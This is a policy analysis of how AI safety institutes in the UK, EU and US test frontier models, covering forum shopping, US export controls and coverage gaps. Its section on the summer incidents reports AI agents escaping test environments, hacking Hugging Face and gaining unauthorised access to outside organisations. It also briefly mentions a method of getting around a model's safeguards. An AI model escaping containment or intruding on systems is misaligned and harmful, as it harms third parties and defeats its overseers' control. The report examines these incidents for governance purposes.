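The same exercise also showed that some repetition within one institute's test was wasted. The teams testing hacking let each agent try every task ten times, but their uncertainty about the success rate barely fell after five attempts. Doubling each agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) brought almost no extra successes. UK AISI cautions that more capable models might make better use of a larger limit.

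To measure duplication between them, institutes would have to record the staff hours, computing costs and developer support that a second test required, and whether its result changed anyone's decision. The Network could collect this information in its next exercise without access to an unreleased model.

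## Whether developers choose the easiest jurisdiction

Repeated tests take up a developer's time as well as an institute's, so a developer has a reason to look for the authority that requires the least of it. It could do this when deciding where to have its offices, where to release a model first, which outside testers to give early access, and whose test result to present to other authorities.

### Moving the office

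A developer cannot escape the AI Act by leaving Europe, because its rules on models apply to any company that places a model on the EU market. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) notes that the systemic-risk rules already cover developers outside the EU. The Act also covers some AI systems from abroad if their output is meant for use in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the Act, quotes the official reason, which is to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation".

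Moving within the EU would not get a developer an easier regulator either, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on models. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, by contrast, a company that moves its main European office can get a new lead authority.

Companies still have some choice over AI regulatory sandboxes, in which they develop and test AI systems under an authority's guidance. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies apply to the national scheme that seems least strict. Sandbox arbitrage concerns the products that companies build and would not change who supervises the models inside them.

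A law can apply to a foreign company and still be hard to enforce. *Red Teaming AI Policy* mentions lawyers in Italy and South Korea who felt they had little leverage over websites hosted in the United States. The Commission has more leverage over a developer with large European sales than over one that gives its model away and has no staff or customers in the EU.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes the wider case for giving up safety rules to gain speed. The warning is more plausible for rules that depend on where a company trains its models, as national copyright law may, than for rules that depend on where it sells them. Developers also have few places to go, since two countries control about 90% of frontier computing power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's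 *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### Releasing somewhere else first

A developer can avoid a market's rules by staying out of that market, or postpone them by releasing there later. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The study covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

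| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases that came late or not at all | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases that came late or not at all | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to a model while it ranked as the most capable | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

Even the 71-day delay was only partial, because European software developers could use Claude 3 Opus through its programming interface on the same day as Americans.

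GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text-only models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support.

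Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold its multimodal models, which handle more than text, from the EU comes closest to forum shopping. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that the company would still release them in the UK, although British law includes the GDPR's rules. GovAI attributes the general difference between the two markets to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, companies respond to how regulators apply the law as well as to its text.

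However, we can learn little about safety testing from most of the delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

The study has other limits. A developer may publicly blame regulation for a delay that also has a commercial cause, and outsiders can rarely check this. The comparison would miss a model that its developer delayed everywhere, because the US is the baseline. The percentages are based on the number of releases, so they do not show how many people went without a model or how much they needed it.

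Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. They limited several other releases, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations (known as trusted access). GovAI suggests that clearer guidance from regulators and more experienced compliance staff at the companies may explain the improvement.

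*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider the delays when they design AI rules. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb reply that developers should make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Both arguments can be right, since a delay may protect people's data while depriving them of a useful product.

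The same trade-off arises in the debate over a British testing law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that overly strict rules could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much. GovAI's figures partly support that warning, because companies have withheld models over regulation before. But a short official test may deter a developer far less than uncertainty over whether it trained its model lawfully.

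### Choosing who sees a model early

Anthropic gave several outside testers access to Fable 5 before launching it in June 2026. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. A company that wanted only a lenient verdict would be unlikely to invite so many people to look for faults.

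But Anthropic still chose its testers, and a developer might choose UK AISI because it has experience or because it lacks power. To tell which reason applied, an outsider would need to know which testers the developer had turned down and why.

The developer also may not have chosen freely. UK AISI could have been unable to test a model because of the Trump administration's request to American companies. Anyone who knew only that the test was missing might wrongly conclude that the developer was avoiding scrutiny.

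### Choosing whose result to present

If authorities accepted each other's tests, a developer could choose the quickest tester and present its result everywhere. Drug companies already make a similar choice when they pick a reference country in the EU.

An example with invented figures shows how the rules on recognition would affect that choice. Suppose countries A and B each require a test before release, which neither the UK nor the US does now. A's tester takes 10 days and finds 50% of serious faults. B's takes 30 days and finds 80%. The developer wants to launch in each country as soon as it can, and before each launch it fixes every fault that a tester has reported.

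| Rule | Developer's fastest choice | Launch in A | Launch in B | Serious faults missed at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | Both tests, in parallel | Day 10 | Day 30 | 50% in A; at most 20% in B |
| Full recognition | A's test only | Day 10 | Day 10 | 50% in both |
| Recognition only of testers that find at least 70% | Both tests, in parallel | Day 10 | Day 30 | 50% in A; at most 20% in B |

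Without recognition, B's users may benefit from both A's test and B's. If A's tester misses 50% of faults, B's misses 20%, and their misses are independent, the model that reaches B's users contains 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the original faults. Under full recognition it contains 50%, even though B's tester is as good as before.

A cautious developer might still choose the slower test. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault and each day of delay costs the developer $1 million. The slower test costs an extra $20 million and catches a fault that the quick one would miss in 3% of launches (0.1 × 0.3). It saves the developer money only if a missed fault would cost it more than about $667 million. The developer would count lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, but it would have no financial reason to count harm to others that it never had to pay for.

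With a minimum standard, B is as well protected as it was without recognition. The developer can now also take B's test alone and launch in both countries on day 30. This reduces testing from 40 days to 30 and the share of faults missed in A from 50% to 20%. But the developer would give up a 20-day head start in A, and many would probably refuse. If A also wanted the better protection, it would have to apply the standard to its own tester.

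Developers would then look for the fastest tester that meets the standard, so its level matters. If a third tester took 20 days and found exactly 70% of faults, the developer could use it to launch in B ten days sooner, and the share of faults missed there could rise to 30%. B should therefore agree only to a standard it would accept for its own tests. Authorities would also have to measure testers' detection rates before applying such a standard.

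*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers choose among private certifiers. A government commission would license the certifiers and audit them periodically, and competition between them would help keep their rules from growing too complex and expensive. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. In the example, this protection would make a missed fault cheaper for the developer and the quick test more attractive, so the commission's audits would have to be strict.

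The EU already has something close to a minimum standard in the Code of Practice's criteria for outside evaluators.

### The American export controls of June 2026

A developer may be unable to keep its model on the market even if several testers report good results. In June the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one Anthropic model. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to selected users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's letters to the company, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates when the controls ended and access resumed.

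| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The department requires a licence before any foreign person can use either version; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both versions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too. The initial order made no exception for allies, and its wording would have required a licence for UK AISI's foreign staff to continue testing the model.

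A report of a way around Fable's safeguards seems to have prompted the order. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. An administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports that officials had earlier tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

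Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. If that is accurate, the government had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own testing body rated highly.

The Commerce Secretary also set conditions. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

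Evidence about the model's safeguards therefore influenced the decision, but the decision did not depend on a published test or pass mark. National security concerns and the government's relationship with the company also mattered. Neither UK AISI nor the AI Office could have overruled the order by issuing a favourable report.

The government's legal authority for the order is uncertain. The order relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that users see a model's answers but never its weights or source code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those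 answers, but export rules do not usually treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a transfer of it. An American company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

In November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a formal rule on remote access to computing hardware. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies getting around export limits by using data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and its licence requirement for data centres applies to those that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule does not settle whether using a finished model counts as an export.

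The June order showed other countries that their regulators can lose access to a model they never objected to. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation, where the possibility of Washington denying access to GPS helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo. A developer's home country therefore matters much more for export controls than for the rules of the markets where the developer sells.

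### How much forum shopping there is

There is good evidence that companies delay or withhold models because of regulation, though it mostly concerns data protection. There seems to be no public case of a developer choosing an AI tester because it was lenient, or using one institute's favourable result to avoid another's test. Such cases would be hard to detect, and developers have little to gain from them yet because no institute's approval gives access to a market. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if authorities started to recognise each other's results.

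The predictions also deserve some caution, because companies that want lighter rules benefit from saying that strict ones will drive them away, and research on sandboxes is based mainly on how companies have behaved in other fields. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) left open whether forum shopping would help or harm AI governance overall. Forum shopping can delay or weaken rules, but it can also let weaker countries challenge an arrangement that serves them badly.

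The same paper argues that successful forum shopping depends on power, and that the United States has led most of the successful international examples. This fits the events of 2026, when the American government made the clearest attempts to control who could use or test a new model.

Repeating GovAI's study for the months since August 2026 would be a better test of whether developers delay releasing models in the EU, now that the Commission can demand access and impose fines under the AI Act.

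## Models and risks that no regulator tests before release

Coverage gaps are easier to document than forum shopping because journalists often find out when a government institute has not received a model, while outsiders rarely learn why a developer chose one tester over another. The best-documented case of 2026 concerns Anthropic's Mythos models.

### Who tested the Mythos models

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to twelve large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations because it feared that wider access could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. UK AISI also tested the model. Mythos Preview finished the institute's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to the law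 firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

EU bodies learned much less. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Claude Mythos. The BSI had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that her office was also talking to Anthropic but had not gained access either.

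The table shows what is publicly known about later models. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Model and release date in 2026 | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April | Tested in April | No known tests at the time |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic), June | Testing by July | ENISA testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic), 1 September | No access before release | ENISA had no access when it received Mythos 5 |
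| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September | Tested before release | ENISA had access by 10 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 17 November | Tested before release | Not known |

The EU first gained access to a Mythos model five months after Anthropic announced the line. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) links the access to Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets out developers' duties, and the power to demand a model comes from Article 92. Regnier's wording suggests that the Commission negotiated for the model rather than ordering Anthropic to supply it.

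No one has publicly confirmed that the AI Office itself has tested any Mythos model. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, but it supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so its findings could reach the people who enforce it.

### Why the EU had to wait

The Decoder blames a lack of capacity at the AI Office, where rigid pay and slow hiring had left important posts empty. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above normal government rates. On this view, Anthropic worked with UK AISI because it could tell the company something useful about its model.

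Capacity cannot explain everything, because OpenAI treated the same EU bodies differently from Anthropic. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit software weaknesses. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival Anthropic, which had just turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

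The AI Act did not help the EU that spring. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on models until August, and Laura Caroli, a researcher who worked on the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Mythos was not on the market. Regnier promised in May that the Commission would obtain access "if needed" once its powers took effect. If the Commission still lacks access to a model on the EU market that it wants to test, the cause is now more likely to be a shortage of testers or a decision not to use its powers.

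### Why UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1

The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, and that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute. Anthropic did give the model to comparable American organisations, so it may have had government testing, but no British or EU body could check the results for itself.

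Anthropic did not explain the decision directly. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which the company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". The company added that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly also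 covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*).

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, which is puzzling if the policy covered every model. American officials may have finished with that model earlier, or Anthropic may have acted before it received the White House's request. The public reports do not establish when the White House made that request.

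A model that is good at finding security holes could find some in government systems, and American officials would understandably want to fix them before anyone else had the model. But even a short delay can remove a foreign tester's chance to influence a release. A full 30-day American review would have used up all 22 days that SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

According to The Straits Times, the administration dropped the request in October. But nothing obliges developers to share their models, and it is not publicly known whether Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1.

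Some critics concluded that Britain needs compulsory testing. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". A law would help if a developer wanted to sell a model in Britain without showing it to the institute, but it might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers.

Adding more foreign institutes would not necessarily have helped either. Suppose, with invented figures, that three institutes each have an 80% chance of getting a new American model early. If their chances are independent, at least one will get it early 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). If all three depend on the same decision in Washington, the figure is 80%, the same as with one institute. Having several institutes protects much better against one company's refusal than against a government that can stop every company at once.

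### The summer incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. UK AISI had an accident during its own hacking tests that month, but it caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

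Release tests cannot address the risk these incidents exposed, because the testing itself was dangerous. An authority that examined only finished models would have acted too late. It would also have needed to know how securely each company ran its own experiments.

The AI Office's response has followed the ordinary steps of an EU investigation. Both companies first gave it documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by other outlets. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy commissioner, said the office's first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor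 the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The 60-member Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models, according to the European Commission. Its members reportedly warned that leading developers' security was inadequate and that many incidents might go unreported.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could begin that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

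Even an investigation opened in December would start about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime. The investigations may still improve how developers contain their models, but they are too slow to serve as a check on any particular release.

American authorities have also acted after the event. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Five days later the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Axios. Neither step requires anyone to inspect a test environment before an experiment starts.

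### Two readings of the research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. CMS points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Legislators probably had planned trials in mind, such as trying out a product on real customers, and it is unclear how the wording applies to an agent that left a closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

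Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the incidents fall outside the Act because it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," as Scannell told Euronews, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development, and doubts that legislators imagined such a case.

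A Commission official, speaking anonymously, described the exemption more narrowly. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

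Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording, since companies do not normally put products on the market by accident. But it would mean that a model could damage European businesses and the EU's main AI regulator would have no say until the developer started selling it. The official's reading avoids this problem but applies only once something has gone wrong, so a careless developer whose agents happened not to escape would face no action. Governments regulate how laboratories contain dangerous viruses before any escape, but on either reading the AI Act has no equivalent rules for closed tests of unreleased models.

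The Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the developer later released the model in the EU, the Commission could ask whether the developer's risk assessment had properly addressed the escape. It would then be enforcing a duty that applies to released models, using the failed test as evidence. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for a company testing a model it already sold in the EU.

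This gap exists because the law is missing or at least uncertain. More testing institutes would not settle what the exemption means. A court might have to do that, or legislators could add a specific duty to keep tests secure.

### Models that stay inside the company

EU guidelines partly cover models that only their developer uses. According to The Decoder, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service in the EU or if it affects the rights of people there.

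A company that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers to ban would therefore probably be covered. Coverage is much less clear for a model that only helps engineers in California design its successor. A lawyer for the Commission might argue that the successor could not have been built without the earlier model, but this would stretch the meaning of "essential" a long way, since companies use many tools to develop their products.

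UK AISI and CAISI can test such a model only if the developer agrees. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would extend to internal use, but officials would first need a way to learn about the risk.

These gaps exist mainly because no law requires developers to give testers access. If a company shows its internal models to no outsiders, five institutes will learn no more about them than one would. Having several institutes test the same model could help only if its developer is already willing to allow outside testing. An institute with different expertise might then notice something the first had missed.

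### Releases to selected organisations

A trusted-access release gives a model to some outsiders but not to the public, which leaves regulators in an awkward position. Anthropic distributes Mythos 5.1 through one scheme for defensive security professionals and another for life scientists. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the model has looser safeguards than the company's public models. Vetting users reduces the risk of misuse but does not show how the model would behave if a user made a mistake or lost control of an account.

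Whether EU law applies probably depends on who receives the model. If a developer supplied it commercially to a bank in Frankfurt, the Commission could reasonably say that the model was on the EU market, however few customers it had. It would be harder to apply the AI Act to a model released only to American organisations. CMS raises the case of a model that is blocked in the EU but that someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems. The Act covers some AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but CMS considers it unclear whether that rule would cover such an attack.

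Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. American officials are therefore likely to know about a restricted model well before foreign officials do.

When a model is released only in the US, European regulators have neither access to it nor a clear legal basis for demanding access. Once European customers have the model, the Commission has a much stronger legal case, and if it still didn't test the model, the reason would more likely be a staff shortage or a decision not to. Foreign institutes could ask approved users in their own countries what they had received. They could also ask the US government to share its test results, which might be easier to obtain than the model.

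### Open-weight models with no early access

Some developers publish a model's weights without first showing the model to any outside institute, so outside testing starts too late to prevent a dangerous release.

The delay matters more as these models improve. In July, UK AISI found that the best Chinese open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap held, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Once people had downloaded an equivalent open model, no company could restrict it the way Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview.

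Lack of access keeps regulators from testing some models before release. The August US framework deliberately excludes all open models. EU law covers them if they carry systemic risk and are on the EU market, but the Commission has little leverage over a foreign developer with no European staff or sales. The Commission could still ask European companies that host the model to cooperate.

After a model is released, it is useful for several institutes to be able to test it. They need no permission to test downloaded weights, so they can start at once and divide up the risks to test. They can remove safeguards without the developer's help and publish their findings without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Their main limit is then capacity, so a British institute testing for hacking and a French one testing for biological risks could warn the public sooner than either could alone.

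### Older models and the August 2027 date

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. Legislators deliberately allowed this delay to give companies time to produce documents and assessments for models they had trained before the rules applied.

The risk from older models is probably modest, because the best models have advanced a great deal since mid-2025. Any institute can also test the older models' public versions. But an old model can become more dangerous when users connect it to better tools, and the Commission would find it hard to respond. It needs evidence of a breach to issue an urgent order, and a provider that still has time to comply may not have committed one.

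More overlap between testers would reveal such problems but would not give the Commission the power to fix them. The gap will mostly close by itself in eight months. Until then, the easiest precaution would be to repeat a few tests on the most widely used old models.

### Risks outside the American hacking tests

The August US framework covers only models that pass a hacking threshold, so it could miss a model that is unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The agents in the summer incidents showed skill at hacking, but they also went beyond the limits of their tests. A benchmark that tests whether a model can break into a network does not show whether it will do so without permission.

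The administration chose this scope. It could have included other risks in a voluntary framework, and CAISI can still test for them under its own agreements. CAISI's small budget may have influenced the choice, as may officials' alarm about hacking in the spring.

Other testers can fill this gap more easily than any other. SecureBio covered biology for GPT-6.2 Astra, and UK AISI tested the conduct of GPT-6 Astra. If American agencies concentrate on hacking, a British or EU team could add more by examining the other risks than by repeating the hacking tests. This division of work would fail if Washington again asked companies to withhold their models, because public testers could then no longer examine the risks the Americans had left out.

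### Powers without enough testers

The AI Office can now demand access to a model on the EU market, but it also needs staff who can test it. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe before the office gained its powers, reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. UK AISI had more than twice as many technical staff as the office had safety staff. The 40 also have to read companies' safety documents, answer national authorities and prepare any cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

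There is no public record so far of the Commission using its power to order access to a model for testing. It may lack staff, prefer negotiation, or fear a dispute with the American government, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reasons apply. Hiring or borrowing testers would help with a staff shortage, but would make no difference if the Commission had enough people and was unwilling to use them.

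## Proposals for dividing the work

The European Commission can demand access to a model but has few people to test it. UK AISI has the staff for testing but cannot require developers to give it access. Reformers have proposed four ways to combine testing expertise with the power to demand access. The table shows who would do what under each.

| Proposal | Sets the standard | Gets access | Runs the test | Acts on the result |
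|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supranational body | The body, within EU law | The body, by legal order | Its own staff and national experts on loan | The body |
| National institutes test, regulators decide | Institutes, jointly where they can agree | Institutes, by agreement or under national law | Institutes | Each country's regulator |
| Mutual recognition or common accreditation | The participating authorities together | Any accredited tester | Any accredited tester | Each authority, which must accept the result |
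| International agency | The agency, with national regulators | The regulator in the developer's home country | The developer or an outside tester, under that regulator | The home regulator; other countries can close their markets |

### One European body

Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen come closest to proposing a single body that both tests and decides. The EU enforcement agency they propose would be free of the Commission's trade concerns and would work in joint teams with national officials to examine the most capable models.

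Under this arrangement, a tester who found a serious fault would not have to persuade a separate authority to act. But if the agency's testers overlooked a danger, no second authority in the EU would be looking for it. Supporters could reply that one body can run two teams with different methods and keep their results separate until both finish.

That reply depends on having enough testers, and strict independence rules would reduce their number further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. Rotating evaluators between companies is a milder safeguard, but each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. An agency with two teams to fill would probably have to hire some former company staff and keep them away from decisions about their old employers.

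The agency would also lack access to some secret information. A European official with a security clearance could see the classified American hacking tests only if the US government agreed. European governments could share their own intelligence with a few cleared team members, but some might hesitate to share it with officials from 26 other countries.

Making the agency independent of trade politics would also distance it from elected politicians. The Meroni doctrine would partly address this by pushing legislators to write the criteria for stopping a release themselves. The agency would then apply the legislators' political choice, and judges could check whether it had done so properly.

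### Institutes test and regulators decide

Other reformers would keep testing and enforcement in separate institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this separation could develop within each country and how international institutions could support it.

Under Belfield's plan, developers would first have to tell their government about the largest training runs before starting them, and later would also have to submit a risk assessment. Public institutes and other outsiders would test models during and after training. Eventually, a regulator could use their evidence to decide whether to allow a release. If the evidence was not reassuring, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model.

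The institutes could specialise. For example, one could study biological risks and another could study how models work internally. Belfield expects companies to support some coordination because they do not want to give the same information to a dozen authorities in different forms.

This proposal has supporters in Britain and Brussels. The research group that wants a British regulator alongside UK AISI favours the same split. The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen wants national AI safety bodies to cooperate more closely while the EU continues to enforce its own rules, according to a Politico report cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

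National institutes can employ security-cleared staff who work directly with their country's intelligence agencies, and national parliaments can question the institutes' leaders. But the regulator would depend on testers whose access one government can cut off, as Washington's actions in June and September showed.

To deal with uncooperative companies, Belfield proposes letting them buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Washington would hold much of that power too, although the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also control essential parts of the chip supply chain. A more immediate solution is for the regulator to keep its own right of access to models. If UK AISI could not get a model that was on the EU market, the AI Office could demand access and appoint other testers.

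Testing by several institutes would also place heavy demands on developers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that outside evaluators usually get limited access, information and time. It argues that more access would make tests more rigorous but could strain developers' staff. If four institutes wanted to examine a model's weights in the same fortnight, the developer might give each less access. The institutes would reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which of them would study each risk.

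### Many testers and one accepted result

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) advises countries to begin by comparing methods and testing together, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge led the work, and they do not claim to speak for any government.

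As a useful intermediate step, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a shared registry of the safety claims each institute has checked and the restrictions it worked under. Authorities could then see what they would be accepting before they committed to it.

Common accreditation would let any tester with a recognised licence work for several authorities. The FRONTIER Act would license private verification organisations within the US. If the EU and the UK adopted the same standard, one organisation could test a model for all three. A licence could also come with legal protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends shielding evaluators from liability if they stay within the agreed scope, so that they do not soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit.

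Binding recognition would weaken democratic accountability. British MPs can summon the head of UK AISI, but not the head of an American or French institute whose result Britain had to accept. Defenders can point to medicines, where regulators first assess each other's competence and a country can still suspend a product in an emergency. An AI agreement could include both protections, but it would bind governments very little if they used the emergency exception whenever they disliked a result.

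There are also few testers whose results other countries could recognise. The World Internet Conference's researchers assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 40%, or nine at most, had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing, system-level evaluation and safety audits. The other countries would have to accept results from tests they had no part in.

Some developers would prefer an American organisation to set the terms. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in July. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the industry and the administration could settle on a body like FINRA, the private organisation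 that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision.

Such a body could spread a common standard quickly because most of the leading developers are in the US. But Europe would then depend on an American institution for the tests as well as on American companies for the models.

### An agency that inspects regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify that each country's regulator had adopted and could enforce them. This body would not normally examine companies or models. Aviation works in a similar way. An international organisation sets safety standards, and if a country falls short of them, the US can ban that country's airlines from operating in the US.

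Under one version of the standards, countries would license:

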